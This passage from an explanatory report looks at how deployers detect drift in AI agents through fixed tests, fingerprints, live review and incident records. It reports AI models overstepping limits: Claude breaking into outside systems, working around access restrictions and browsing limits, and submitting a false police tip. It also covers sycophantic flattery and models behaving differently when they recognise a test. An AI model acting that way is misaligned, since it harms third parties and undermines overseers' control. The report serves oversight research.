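Qwen with reasoning on gave the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest prompts, so its scores varied little and small drifts were visible. The other two gave more mixed answers. Detecting a 5-point drift in them would take 50 to 140 questions instead of 30, since halving the detectable drift requires four times as many questions. A more consistent scorer would help little, because scorer inconsistency accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in these comparisons, and most of the rest came from the models' randomness.

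When a comparison finds no drift, Kaplan reports how large a drift it could have missed. For example, with reasoning on, the copy of Qwen trained on 75% harmful advice scored 1.2 points lower on self-interest than the copy trained on correct advice. The 90% interval ran from a fall of 2.9 points to a rise of 0.9, so Kaplan bounds the drift at 2.9 points in either direction. That bound is slightly too tight because the two copies ran on different server instances, and the unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 points between instances.

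Kaplan argues that the scorer's mistakes cancel out because the same scorer rates both versions. This is true of mistakes that add the same amount to both scores, but a scorer that misses real faults will understate a change. Kaplan's scorer for medical answers recognised only 77% of known harmful answers, so a 10-point rise in harmful answers would appear as roughly 7.7 points. The scorer also has to stay the same. If a supplier updates the grading model, the agent may seem to have drifted, and the deployer can check this only by rescoring old answers it has kept.

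### Why an overall score can miss a change

Kaplan had first run a broader set of 47 questions covering seven traits. Across all seven, the model trained entirely on harmful advice scored 2.6 points lower than the unmodified model (interval −8.2 to +2.4). Its self-interest score fell by about 18 points and its oversight score by about 16, though the oversight result was borderline. Anyone who looked only at the overall score would have missed both drops.

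Averaging hides this kind of change. If two of seven equally weighted traits fall by 18 and 16 points and the others stay the same, the average falls by about 5 points, which was within the noise of that run. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also found uneven effects in another small model, trained on wrong career advice. The model's rate of misaligned answers varied widely across 44 questions and was generally highest on those about safety and harm. A refund agent could similarly become careless about identity checks while its average score hardly changed.

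Checking every trait separately raises the risk of a false alarm. With seven independent scores and a 5% false-alarm chance for each, there is a 30% chance that at least one will signal drift when nothing has changed. Kaplan dealt with this by writing new questions for the two traits that had moved and testing them again. With reasoning on, the self-interest drift was 12 points (95% interval 8 to 17) on the new questions, down from 18. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers choose a trait to retest because its first result was large.

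### How reasoning masked the drift

The main experiment compared the same trained models with reasoning on and off. The table shows the percentage-point change in aligned answers on self-interest relative to the copy trained on correct advice, with 95% intervals where Kaplan reports them.

| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 (−2.3 to +2.6) | −4.7 | not tested |
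| 50% | −0.9 (−3.3 to +1.5) | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 (−3.2 to +1.4) | −30.4 (−39.7 to −21.2) | −18.6 (−26.4 to −10.0) |
| 90% | −8.7 (−13.6 to −4.2) | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 (−16.5 to −7.9) | −42.9 (−53.5 to −31.7) | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until harmful answers made up 90% of its training data. With reasoning off, it drifted steadily as the harmful share rose, though the result at a 25% share is on its own compatible with no change. The medical answers followed the same pattern. At a 75% harmful share, Qwen gave harmful advice on 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

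The training also changed the model's internal activity, which Kaplan measured with a published method that tracks how far it moves in a direction associated with power-seeking. At a 75% harmful share, the activity had moved 71% as far as it did at 100%. On its own, this measure would be a poor alarm for harmful change, because the shift from training on correct advice was about twice as large as the further shift from harmful advice.

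A few sentences of reasoning were enough to mask most of the drift. Kaplan limited the reasoning to 256 tokens (word fragments), and in one run at a 75% harmful share, this brief reasoning cut the drift from 23 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots or a repeated stock sentence left a drift of about 15 points, but the evidence that such filler has any effect is weak.

Misaligned plans rarely appeared in the written reasoning before acceptable answers. At the 75% share, the scorer found this pattern in only 6 of 349 cases. Kaplan suggests that the harmful examples, which contained no written reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also let the original safety training influence the answer again. The scale explains part of the effect, but not all of a 30-point drift. Every version scores close to 100% aligned when it reasons, which leaves less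 room for differences.

Only one of the two models could reason, and most doses had a single training run. Kaplan leaves open whether the masking is as complete in larger models. Even so, one clear case is enough to show that a test with reasoning on can't be relied on to judge the same model with reasoning off. If a retailer shortens its agent's reasoning to save money, it should treat the changed agent as a new version and test it again.

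### Questions that look like tests

A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test can pass any set of questions it recognises, however good the scoring is, so fixed questions cannot replace a random sample of real work. Kaplan had two language models rate how test-like the prompts looked, and the average rating was 6 out of 7. Among the 30 self-interest questions, those that looked most like tests drifted no more or less than the others. This is mildly reassuring, but Kaplan had no real users' questions for comparison and could not rule out that recognising the test affected the results.

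### Persona drift in long coding sessions

Kaplan changed the models themselves. An agent's behaviour can also change during a long conversation, because the model reads the earlier part of the conversation each time it responds. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied this using 57 real sessions donated by 29 people. The sessions ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns, and most involved software work with coding agents.

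The researchers copied a session at several points, asked an unrelated question in each copy, and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. One question was about the model's favourite programming language, and a model might say it has no preferences in a fresh chat but choose Python after a long session. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 3, where 3 meant the answer fully kept to the usual assistant style. For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length and structure.

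One experiment tested 23 models on a single session of 1,242 user turns. For 17 of the models, the average score was at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The drop was 0.83 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.28 for GPT-5 and close to zero for Llama 3.3 70B. In a later test of newer models, it was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6.

Across the full collection, the drift was present at the first measurement, a tenth of the way through a session, and declined slightly after that. Coding agents periodically replace older parts of a conversation with a summary to save space. This happened 169 times in the collection and changed the gap by only 0.03 points on average, so deployers can't rely on it to restore the original behaviour.

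The average size of the effect is much less certain. The main scorer measured an average shift of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5, the main model in the full collection. Other scorers disagreed even about the direction of the shift, and the combined result from two of them was indistinguishable from zero. The scorers did agree on which models drifted more. Text from unrelated or shuffled sessions caused similar shifts, so the cause seems to be real working material in general, not the history of one session.

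A coding agent whose persona has changed, so that it says it likes Python, may still write correct code. To look for practical effects, Ding and colleagues asked models for a single command with no introduction or formatting. Four Claude models broke this rule more often, and gave longer answers, after real sessions than after filler. The table compares their persona scores with the typical length of their answers in the 1,242-turn session.

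| Model | Persona score after filler | Persona score after the real session | Answer length relative to filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 2.3 times |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 6.8 times |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 7.5 times |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 7.9 times |

Opus 4.1 showed no persona drift, but its answers lengthened the most. Its persona score was already low after filler, so it had little room to fall. A deployer that needs short, correctly formatted output should test length and format directly.

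The real sessions also helped a model fill in the details of its next tool call when it continued a coding task, because the earlier material contained the relevant file names and error messages. A deployer that wiped the history to prevent drift would lose this information. The deployer could instead keep the history and insert a short reminder of how an assistant should behave. In one test, such a reminder raised the average persona score from 1.54 to 2.91, and stating the instruction twice did equally well. Unrelated reminders raised the score to around 2, so part of the effect came from the interruption itself.

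Another limitation of the 23-model comparison is that every model read a session originally produced with Claude, so some of the drift in other companies' models may be imitation of Claude's style. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found a more serious form of imitation in a simulated stock market, where language models had instructions to maximise a fund's profits. Recent models mostly kept to that goal under pressure, but when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted its drift and failed to correct course. If a retailer's new refund agent will inherit the old one's notes and conversations, the retailer should therefore test the new agent with them.

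### The "Agent Drift" simulation

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports much larger effects in teams of agents that work together over hundreds of interactions. Task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6%, a relative drop of 42%, and human interventions rise from 0.31 to 0.98 per task. Drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions and then accelerates.

These figures describe 847 simulated workflows, not deployed agents. Rath modelled the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models, and simulation parameters determined which outputs counted as correct, so the losses depend on the simulation's assumptions. The paper calls the losses "projected", but its limitations section refers to data from financial services and observation windows of up to 18 months, which could lead a reader to think Rath monitored real companies. The very small p-values don't make the figures more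 realistic, since running more simulations would make the p-values even smaller.

The comparison is also partly circular. Rath sorts systems into stable and drifted groups using an index of 12 measures, including the rate of human intervention, so a finding that the drifted group needs more intervention partly follows from the definition. Deployers could still use the index to help decide what to record, such as which tools an agent chooses and how often people override it. The 42% loss should not go into a risk estimate or a staffing plan.

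Ding and colleagues also found no accelerating drift in the real sessions they studied. Their results do not support the simulation's central pattern, but they do not refute the simulation, because they measured single agents' style of response rather than a team's success at its tasks.

### Behavioural fingerprints

Deployers can also look for changes in how an agent works, even when its final answers still pass. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, summarises each run as 14 numbers, including how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its output was and what the run cost. Bhardwaj calls this summary a *behavioural fingerprint* and compares the average fingerprints of two versions with Hotelling's T² test. For a single feature, the test statistic is

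T² = (n × m/(n + m)) × (difference in averages)²/variance,

where n and m are the numbers of runs from the old and new versions. Suppose the refund agent's average rises from four tool calls to five, with a standard deviation of one, in 20 runs of each version. T² is then 10, well above the 5% cut-off of about 4.1. With several features, the test also allows for correlations between them.

Bhardwaj tried the method with four models on shopping, customer-support and programming tasks. The fingerprint test signalled a change in 86% of checks (79% elsewhere in the paper), and pass-or-fail tests signalled none. Every run passed, so the pass-or-fail tests had no fall in success to detect, and the result does not show that fingerprints find faults those tests miss. Bhardwaj reports no planted faults and describes experiments with them as still in preparation. The paper also gives no measured false-alarm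 rate for the fingerprints, and if the agents had not changed, every signal would be a false alarm.

The claimed savings also need careful interpretation. A sequential test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100, but 22 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 12.7%, compared with 3.0% for 100 runs. The option that costs nothing uses only stored records. Bhardwaj acknowledges that it cannot test a new version of an agent before release, because no records of that version exist yet.

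Kaplan's experiment better shows what this kind of measure can detect, because the change was known. The original Qwen almost never ran out of space while reasoning. After training on correct advice, it ran out at least once on 30% of the prompts, and after training on harmful advice, on 40%. Counting unfinished answers requires no human reviewer or grading model, and it would have shown immediately that something had changed, but it would not have distinguished training on correct advice from training on harmful advice.

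A fair test of fingerprints would need changes of known size and comparisons in which nothing changed. For the underlying models, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a suitable method, which produces 58 altered copies of a model. The alterations range from one step of extra training to severe damage.

### What fixed questions add to live review

Fixed questions are most useful for rare but important situations. Suppose 1% of a small retailer's refund requests concern lost parcels, and an update raises the error rate on those requests from 2% to 30%. The overall error rate rises by only 0.28 percentage points. Reviewers who check 250 random refunds a month will see two or three lost-parcel cases, so they may not notice the change for months. Thirty fixed lost-parcel cases, each in several wordings, would probably reveal a 28-point rise before the update reached any customer.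 In Kaplan's experiment, sets of that size detected drifts of 3 to 11 points.

Test sets are less suited to detecting small, widespread changes. A rise in errors from 1% to 3% across all refunds is smaller than any of Kaplan's sets could reliably detect. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a retailer would need about 760 independent test cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A CUSUM on live reviews would detect it after about 260 reviews on average and would use real customer cases.

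Fixed questions can't be used to estimate the live error rate because they are hand-picked. The right answers can also change. When the retailer shortens its returns window, it has to update the expected answers before it can use the questions to tell whether the agent is wrong.

The retailer would get the most from such a test set by running it twice on the current agent to measure the noise, and then on every new version under the same conditions. It should use the reasoning setting customers will get, repeat the test with reasoning off, and ask some of the questions after a long, realistic conversation. It should report each kind of case separately and confirm any surprising result with new cases. Weekly runs would also catch changes a supplier made without notice, although a single score with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each run would produce one about every 20 weeks.

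If an update fails, the retailer can hold it back while people examine the answers that changed. If it passes, random review of live refunds should continue at the usual rate.

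## Records of change in deployed models

Kaplan knew what had changed in each model because Kaplan had made the changes. A retailer that rents a model from a supplier may not know. It may learn of a change from its own tests, customers' complaints or the supplier, sometimes weeks later. Outside researchers have caught several changes by asking a model the same questions at different times. Suppliers have published accounts of other changes, and these accounts can also give the cause.

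### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then the most widely used models. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the model answered fewer sensitive questions. But GPT-3.5 became much better at identifying primes, and GPT-4 improved on questions that require several facts.

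Chance does not explain the largest drop, a fall of 33 percentage points in GPT-4's accuracy. Kaplan reports that Chen and colleagues also asked the same version the same questions again and found that its answers differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Differences at those rates could change accuracy by at most seven percentage points.

But some of the changes may have been in format rather than ability. Both models made more formatting mistakes in code in June, and a checker that runs each answer exactly as written will reject working code with an extra line of text before or after it. The prime-number score is also ambiguous. A model that can no longer test for primes and guesses at random will score about 50%, but so will one that gives every number the same answer, if half the numbers are prime. Chen and colleagues point to a decline in GPT-4's ability to follow instructions as a common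 factor behind many of the changes.

This objection weakens the claim that GPT-4 had become less capable, but it matters less to a deployer. If the retailer's payment system accepts only a bare number and the agent starts adding a polite sentence, refunds will fail even though the agent still calculates the amounts correctly.

An update by OpenAI caused these changes, and a fixed set of questions revealed them up to three months later. Random review of live work would quickly have exposed the formatting problem in an agent that wrote code, but never the problem with primes in an agent that handled refunds, because no customer asks about primes.

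### One model name, two behaviours

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to people who seem manic or are drawn to conspiracy theories. Another language model played the user for 20 turns, starting from one of 14 opening messages. Graders recorded harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

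A benchmarking project had run the same openings in mid-August 2025, shortly after GPT-5 launched, and the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in early October, using the same API and model name, the model showed much more helpful than harmful behaviour. GPT-5 itself graded both sets of conversations. Two human graders, who scored only the October set, found about 2.6 times as much helpful behaviour as harmful.

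GPT-4o's results on the same test hardly changed between the two dates, so a difference in the simulated user or the grader is unlikely to have caused the reversal. The evidence is still thin, with 14 conversations on each date. Kaplan also points out that neither this audit nor the one by Chen and colleagues states how small a change it could have detected.

The model's name was "gpt-5-chat-latest", which, according to OpenAI's documentation, points to the version of GPT-5 that ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI had therefore not promised a fixed model. A deployer that uses such a name accepts whichever model the supplier assigns to it, and should choose a dated version if the supplier offers one.

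The results from Kirgis and colleagues are better evidence for repeating safety tests on a schedule, and for testing the product that customers use, than for giving up on benchmarks. Rerunning 14 conversations was enough to find the change, so they go too far in concluding that safety benchmarking is "practically for naught" if the model can change so much the next day. The evidence for testing the product comes from October, when GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT website's chat window as through the programming interface, although OpenAI presents the two as versions of the same model.

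The reversal was detected within about seven weeks, and its cause is unknown outside OpenAI. Whether random review would have found it depends on how common the affected conversations are. If they make up one in 1,000, a deployer that reviews 5,000 conversations a month will see about five. Reviewers might notice the change in the model's behavior, but only if they looked at the five together.

### Testing whether the model is still the same

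A retailer could also run a simpler alarm that detects only whether anything has changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a comparison of two samples. The tester sends each prompt several times to both the live interface and a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source.

Suppose the trusted copy approves a borderline refund in 140 of 200 attempts (70%) and the live interface approves it in 110 (55%). Two batches of 200 from a single model would differ by that much only about once in 500 comparisons, so the retailer has good reason to think the model or its settings have changed. Comparing free text is harder because almost every answer is worded differently. To help others develop better tests, Gao and colleagues released a million answers from five models, including versions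 that run at lower numerical precision and versions with a hidden statistical mark in their text.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the method to three "shadow" services, which claim to provide access to well-known models. One service's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave detectably different answers from the official versions on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify that a service is honest, because the test covers only the prompts the tester sent.

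Strict equality is also more than most deployers need. A sensitive enough test would raise an alarm even if a supplier sped up its servers in a way that harmlessly changed a few words. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) instead scores one behaviour, such as toxicity, and lets the deployer set how much change to tolerate. Each new prompt goes to both the old and the new model. A small neural network tries to tell their scores apart, and the test treats its predictions as bets. The alarm goes off when the winnings reach 20 times the initial stake, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, much as the threshold in Wald's test does.

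The test requires the old model to keep running, so a retailer cannot use it once the supplier has withdrawn that model. The retailer could save the old model's answers to a fixed set of prompts beforehand, but those answers would not help with new kinds of request.

### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

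OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its checks. The automated tests generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company tracked their ratings, preferences and usage. However, some of the expert testers who try out each model before launch had reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the positive test results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

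The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The A/B test used the same kind of ratings. A model trained to win users' approval tends to do well in a test that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good for them. The retailer would run a similar risk if it judged its agent by customer satisfaction, which was a poor guide to success in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues.

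OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday 27 April, about three days after the release began, it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Random review could have caught the problem before launch if reviewers had been looking for flattery. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but none of its launch tests measured it. If 5% of the old version's answers and 20% of the new version's had broken this rule, reviewers who read about 75 random answers from each would have had an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The A/B test had a suitable sample of real use, but nobody judged the answers against the rule. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed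 to blocking launches based on testers' impressions, even when A/B results look good.

### Three faults at Anthropic

A model's answers can get worse even if the model itself does not change. In August and September 2025, Anthropic had three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

| Fault | Models | Began | First fix or rollback |
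|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September |
| A wrong setting corrupted some of the text | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
| A compiler bug sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Around 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one go there too, so a few users had a long run of poor answers while most noticed nothing.

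The first signal was complaints from users, which began in early August. Anthropic could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month. On 12 September, 38 days after the routing fault began, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, that it had identified the root causes. Willison (2025), in a blog post about the same log, mentions an earlier fault that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

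Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so benchmark scores hardly fell. The evaluations were noisy and did not run continuously on the live systems where the routing went wrong. The symptoms also differed between platforms, which made the reports look like unrelated complaints. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so the engineers could not simply read a random sample.

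A random sample would probably not have revealed the routing fault in its first weeks. Suppose an agent normally gets 1% of decisions wrong, but 20% when a request goes to the wrong server. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, its overall error rate would rise only to 1.15%. A deployer comparing reviews from before and after the change would need about 72,000 from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. With 16% of requests misrouted, as at the fault's peak, the overall error rate would be about 4%. A CUSUM set to detect a rise from 1% to 3% would signal after about 150 reviews if the misrouted share stayed at 16%.

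Anthropic could have done far better by sampling separately from each kind of server. At the same hypothetical error rates, about 40 reviewed answers from each kind would have given an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only a supplier can sample this way, because customers don't know which server handled their request. The supplier still has to think of the server as a possible cause before it chooses how to group the answers.

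The text corruption could be detected without human reviewers. It sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and a few lines of code can check every answer for them. Anthropic later added such a check. It also developed more sensitive evaluations and planned to run evaluations continuously on its live systems.

### Four break-ins among 481 million transcripts

In two reports from autumn 2026, Anthropic describes harmful actions its models took during the company's tests and internal use. These actions do not necessarily reflect a change in the models. If a model has always had a very small chance of doing something seriously harmful, a CUSUM may have nothing to detect.

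Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during tests of hacking skill that an outside partner had built. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given Claude access to the real internet.

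Anthropic found three of the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the model did. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, because the list of transcripts to search left them out. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in it, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January.

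Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

Random human review had almost no chance of finding these incidents. If each was in a single transcript, people would have had to read about 254 million of the 481 million transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Searching every transcript is the only practical method for events this rare, but the result depends on the searcher's sensitivity. The search caught all four known incidents, but this was a small test. The result is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 47%, and the people who designed the search already knew what those incidents looked like. Claude was also reviewing the work of other Claude models, with which it may share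 blind spots.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less serious actions that Claude took on real websites. In some cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In others, it got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-browsing tool and submitted sensitive forms it should not have.

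One of those forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the details. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved killing and filled in the tip form. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty.

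The instructions had forbidden Claude to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they had not ruled out submitting forms. Anthropic attributes most of the actions in its report to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. In this case, however, Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. The immediate cause was therefore a gap in the instructions, combined with a connection to live websites.

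Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 or 8 October. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police only then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The spam marking limited the harm, but the police still called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

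Reviewing 5% of the runs at random would have given Anthropic only a 5% chance of finding the tip. Checking by type of action would have worked much better, because submitting a form is a distinct step that software can log every time, so the system could have held each submission until a person approved it. The retailer could do the same with any action its agent takes outside the refund system.

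In response, Anthropic has disconnected all its internal evaluations from the live internet until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also built tools that blocked every case in the report when it tested them. The tools were meant to stop those cases, so this result is only weak evidence that they would block new ones.

### Which incidents become public

These cases cannot show how often deployed models change or misbehave. Researchers are more likely to publish an audit that finds a dramatic change than one that finds none, and companies largely decide for themselves what to disclose. Bot Mutiny also reports that Google's Gemini model guessed its way into three real companies' websites during a test in May 2026, and that Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it. Anthropic supplies most of the company accounts here, which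 may reflect a greater willingness to publish rather than a worse record. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that studies AI oversight, welcomed Anthropic's October disclosures but argued that they showed the need for independent verification.

Selection also makes detection look faster than it is, because a problem that nobody has found yet has no recorded delay. When Anthropic first reported the break-ins, on 30 July 2026, it listed three and missed a fourth, which had happened in January.

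## How much review takes place: usage records, surveys and official inquiries

Anthropic found its four break-ins by going back over old transcripts. Someone who works with an agent every day can check its actions as they happen, but people tend to let more of them run without individual approval as they gain experience. This may be because months of checked work have shown the agent to be reliable, or simply because they have grown used to it, and a record of how much they check would look the same either way.

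### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on logs from the coding agent Claude Code and from the interface that other companies' software uses to access Claude. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

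More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. It notes that this suits software, which people can test before they release it. However, a refund agent can pay the wrong customer before anyone has time to interrupt.

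Experience could justify less checking. If a user had checked all 750 sessions and found no serious fault, the upper bound on the share of sessions with such a fault would be 0.4%, compared with 5.8% after 50 sessions. The bound would be 1.0% if the user noticed only 39% of faults, the success rate in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. If only the latest 100 sessions used the current model, those sessions alone would give a bound of 3.0%, even with perfect checking. Sessions whose results the user never examined would not lower the bound. Anthropic's figures do not measure how carefully users examined results, so they cannot show how many users had good reason to check less.

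The rise in automatic approval may also partly reflect which users reach 750 sessions. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so users who reached 750 sessions averaged at least about five a day. They may have been willing to let the agent run from the start, while people with bad experiences may have stopped using it. Anthropic adds that some users may have been changing a default setting they disliked.

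More interruptions do not necessarily mean closer attention. A user who approves each action can reject a bad one when asked, so has less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. When Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, the most common was supplying missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Users correct only the problems they notice, so an interruption rate of 9% does not show how many of the turns that needed correcting went unnoticed.

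Anthropic's data on its own staff come closer to linking trust with performance. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. However, Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded. The success rate also covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure appears to cover all sessions.

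### Telling evidence from habit

As people become familiar with an agent, they usually gather evidence about it too. But when a supplier replaces the model or a reviewer finds a serious error, they have less evidence that the agent is reliable, even though it is still familiar. They should then check more for a while, as Dodge's plan requires after every error, but someone acting from habit will carry on as before. Claude Code users now average 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later analysis by Anthropic, so they have plenty of time to form habits.

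Anthropic could test this by comparing each user's approvals before and after a new model or a serious mistake. Its published figures are only weak evidence. The 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and the growth was smooth across model releases. If users had supervised new models more closely at first, turn length might have dipped after each release. But this measure reflects only the longest turns, about one in a thousand, and more ambitious tasks or a better product could have hidden a dip.

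The retailer can test its own reviewers more directly. Suppose they averaged 40 seconds per refund in March and 15 seconds in June. They may have become more skilled, or automation bias may have led them to stop looking closely. If they also caught 60% of planted errors in March but only 30% in June, greater skill does not explain the faster reviews. With about 42 planted errors of similar difficulty in each month, the retailer would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size. To avoid reducing review out of habit, the retailer can also require a set amount of review evidence before each reduction, much as Utah requires phases in its trial of AI prescription renewals.

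### Human involvement in other agents

To study agents beyond its own product, Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls, each a single action such as running a program or sending a message. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that experienced users may do more of the complex work.

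These percentages measure human involvement, which may not include review, since a person who gave the agent its instructions may never have checked what it did. Anthropic's manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the company treats the figures as upper bounds. It also says it cannot see reviews that customers carry out later in their own systems, so the true level of review could be higher or lower.

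Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared irreversible. If that share were typical, requiring approval for every irreversible action would interrupt an agent about once in 125 calls, which is a light burden for strong protection. However, nearly half the calls came from software engineering and only a few per cent from customer service. A refund agent may settle a case in a handful of calls, one of which sends money, so the retailer would face far more frequent interruptions.

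### What organisations report

Surveys can reach organisations whose logs outsiders cannot see. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams. It found that 74% of the agents in production depended mainly on human evaluation and 68% took at most ten steps before needing human intervention. This suggests that many deployers gave their agents short tasks and kept people involved.

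"Human evaluation" can mean developers judging test answers before launch or staff checking live decisions. A team that reads every output and a team that reads ten a month could both truthfully say they use it. Survey respondents may also describe the company's policy even when daily practice falls short of it, and they may not know how many errors their reviewers miss.

Surveys would be more useful if they asked for numbers rather than descriptions. They could ask how many live decisions people reviewed last month, who or what selected those decisions, how many errors the reviewers confirmed, and how many planted errors they caught. They could also ask when the organisation last reduced review and what evidence it had at the time. This last question most directly tests whether a deployer bases its trust in an agent on evidence, and a deployer that cannot answer it has probably set its level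 of review by habit or cost.

### NIST's inquiry into monitoring

Rao and colleagues based their review for NIST on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. The workshop participants were 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 members of NIST's AI consortium, a total of 216, although the report elsewhere gives a total of more than 250. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments and excerpts from the papers by theme. The resulting catalogue of practitioners' difficulties cannot show how common each difficulty is among deployers, because the organisers invited people with an interest in monitoring.

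Human monitoring is hard to sustain when a system spreads quickly to new users and places. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that people may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring. Participants asked how human labelling should work alongside a model acting as judge, and pointed to the added cost of keeping a person involved. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The review leaves open how often to monitor and how to balance automated and human checks.

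If the purpose is only to measure an error rate, the number of reviews needed hardly changes as the agent makes more decisions, but approving decisions before they take effect becomes more work. Each new country or product line may also need its own sample, since its error rate could differ from the average.

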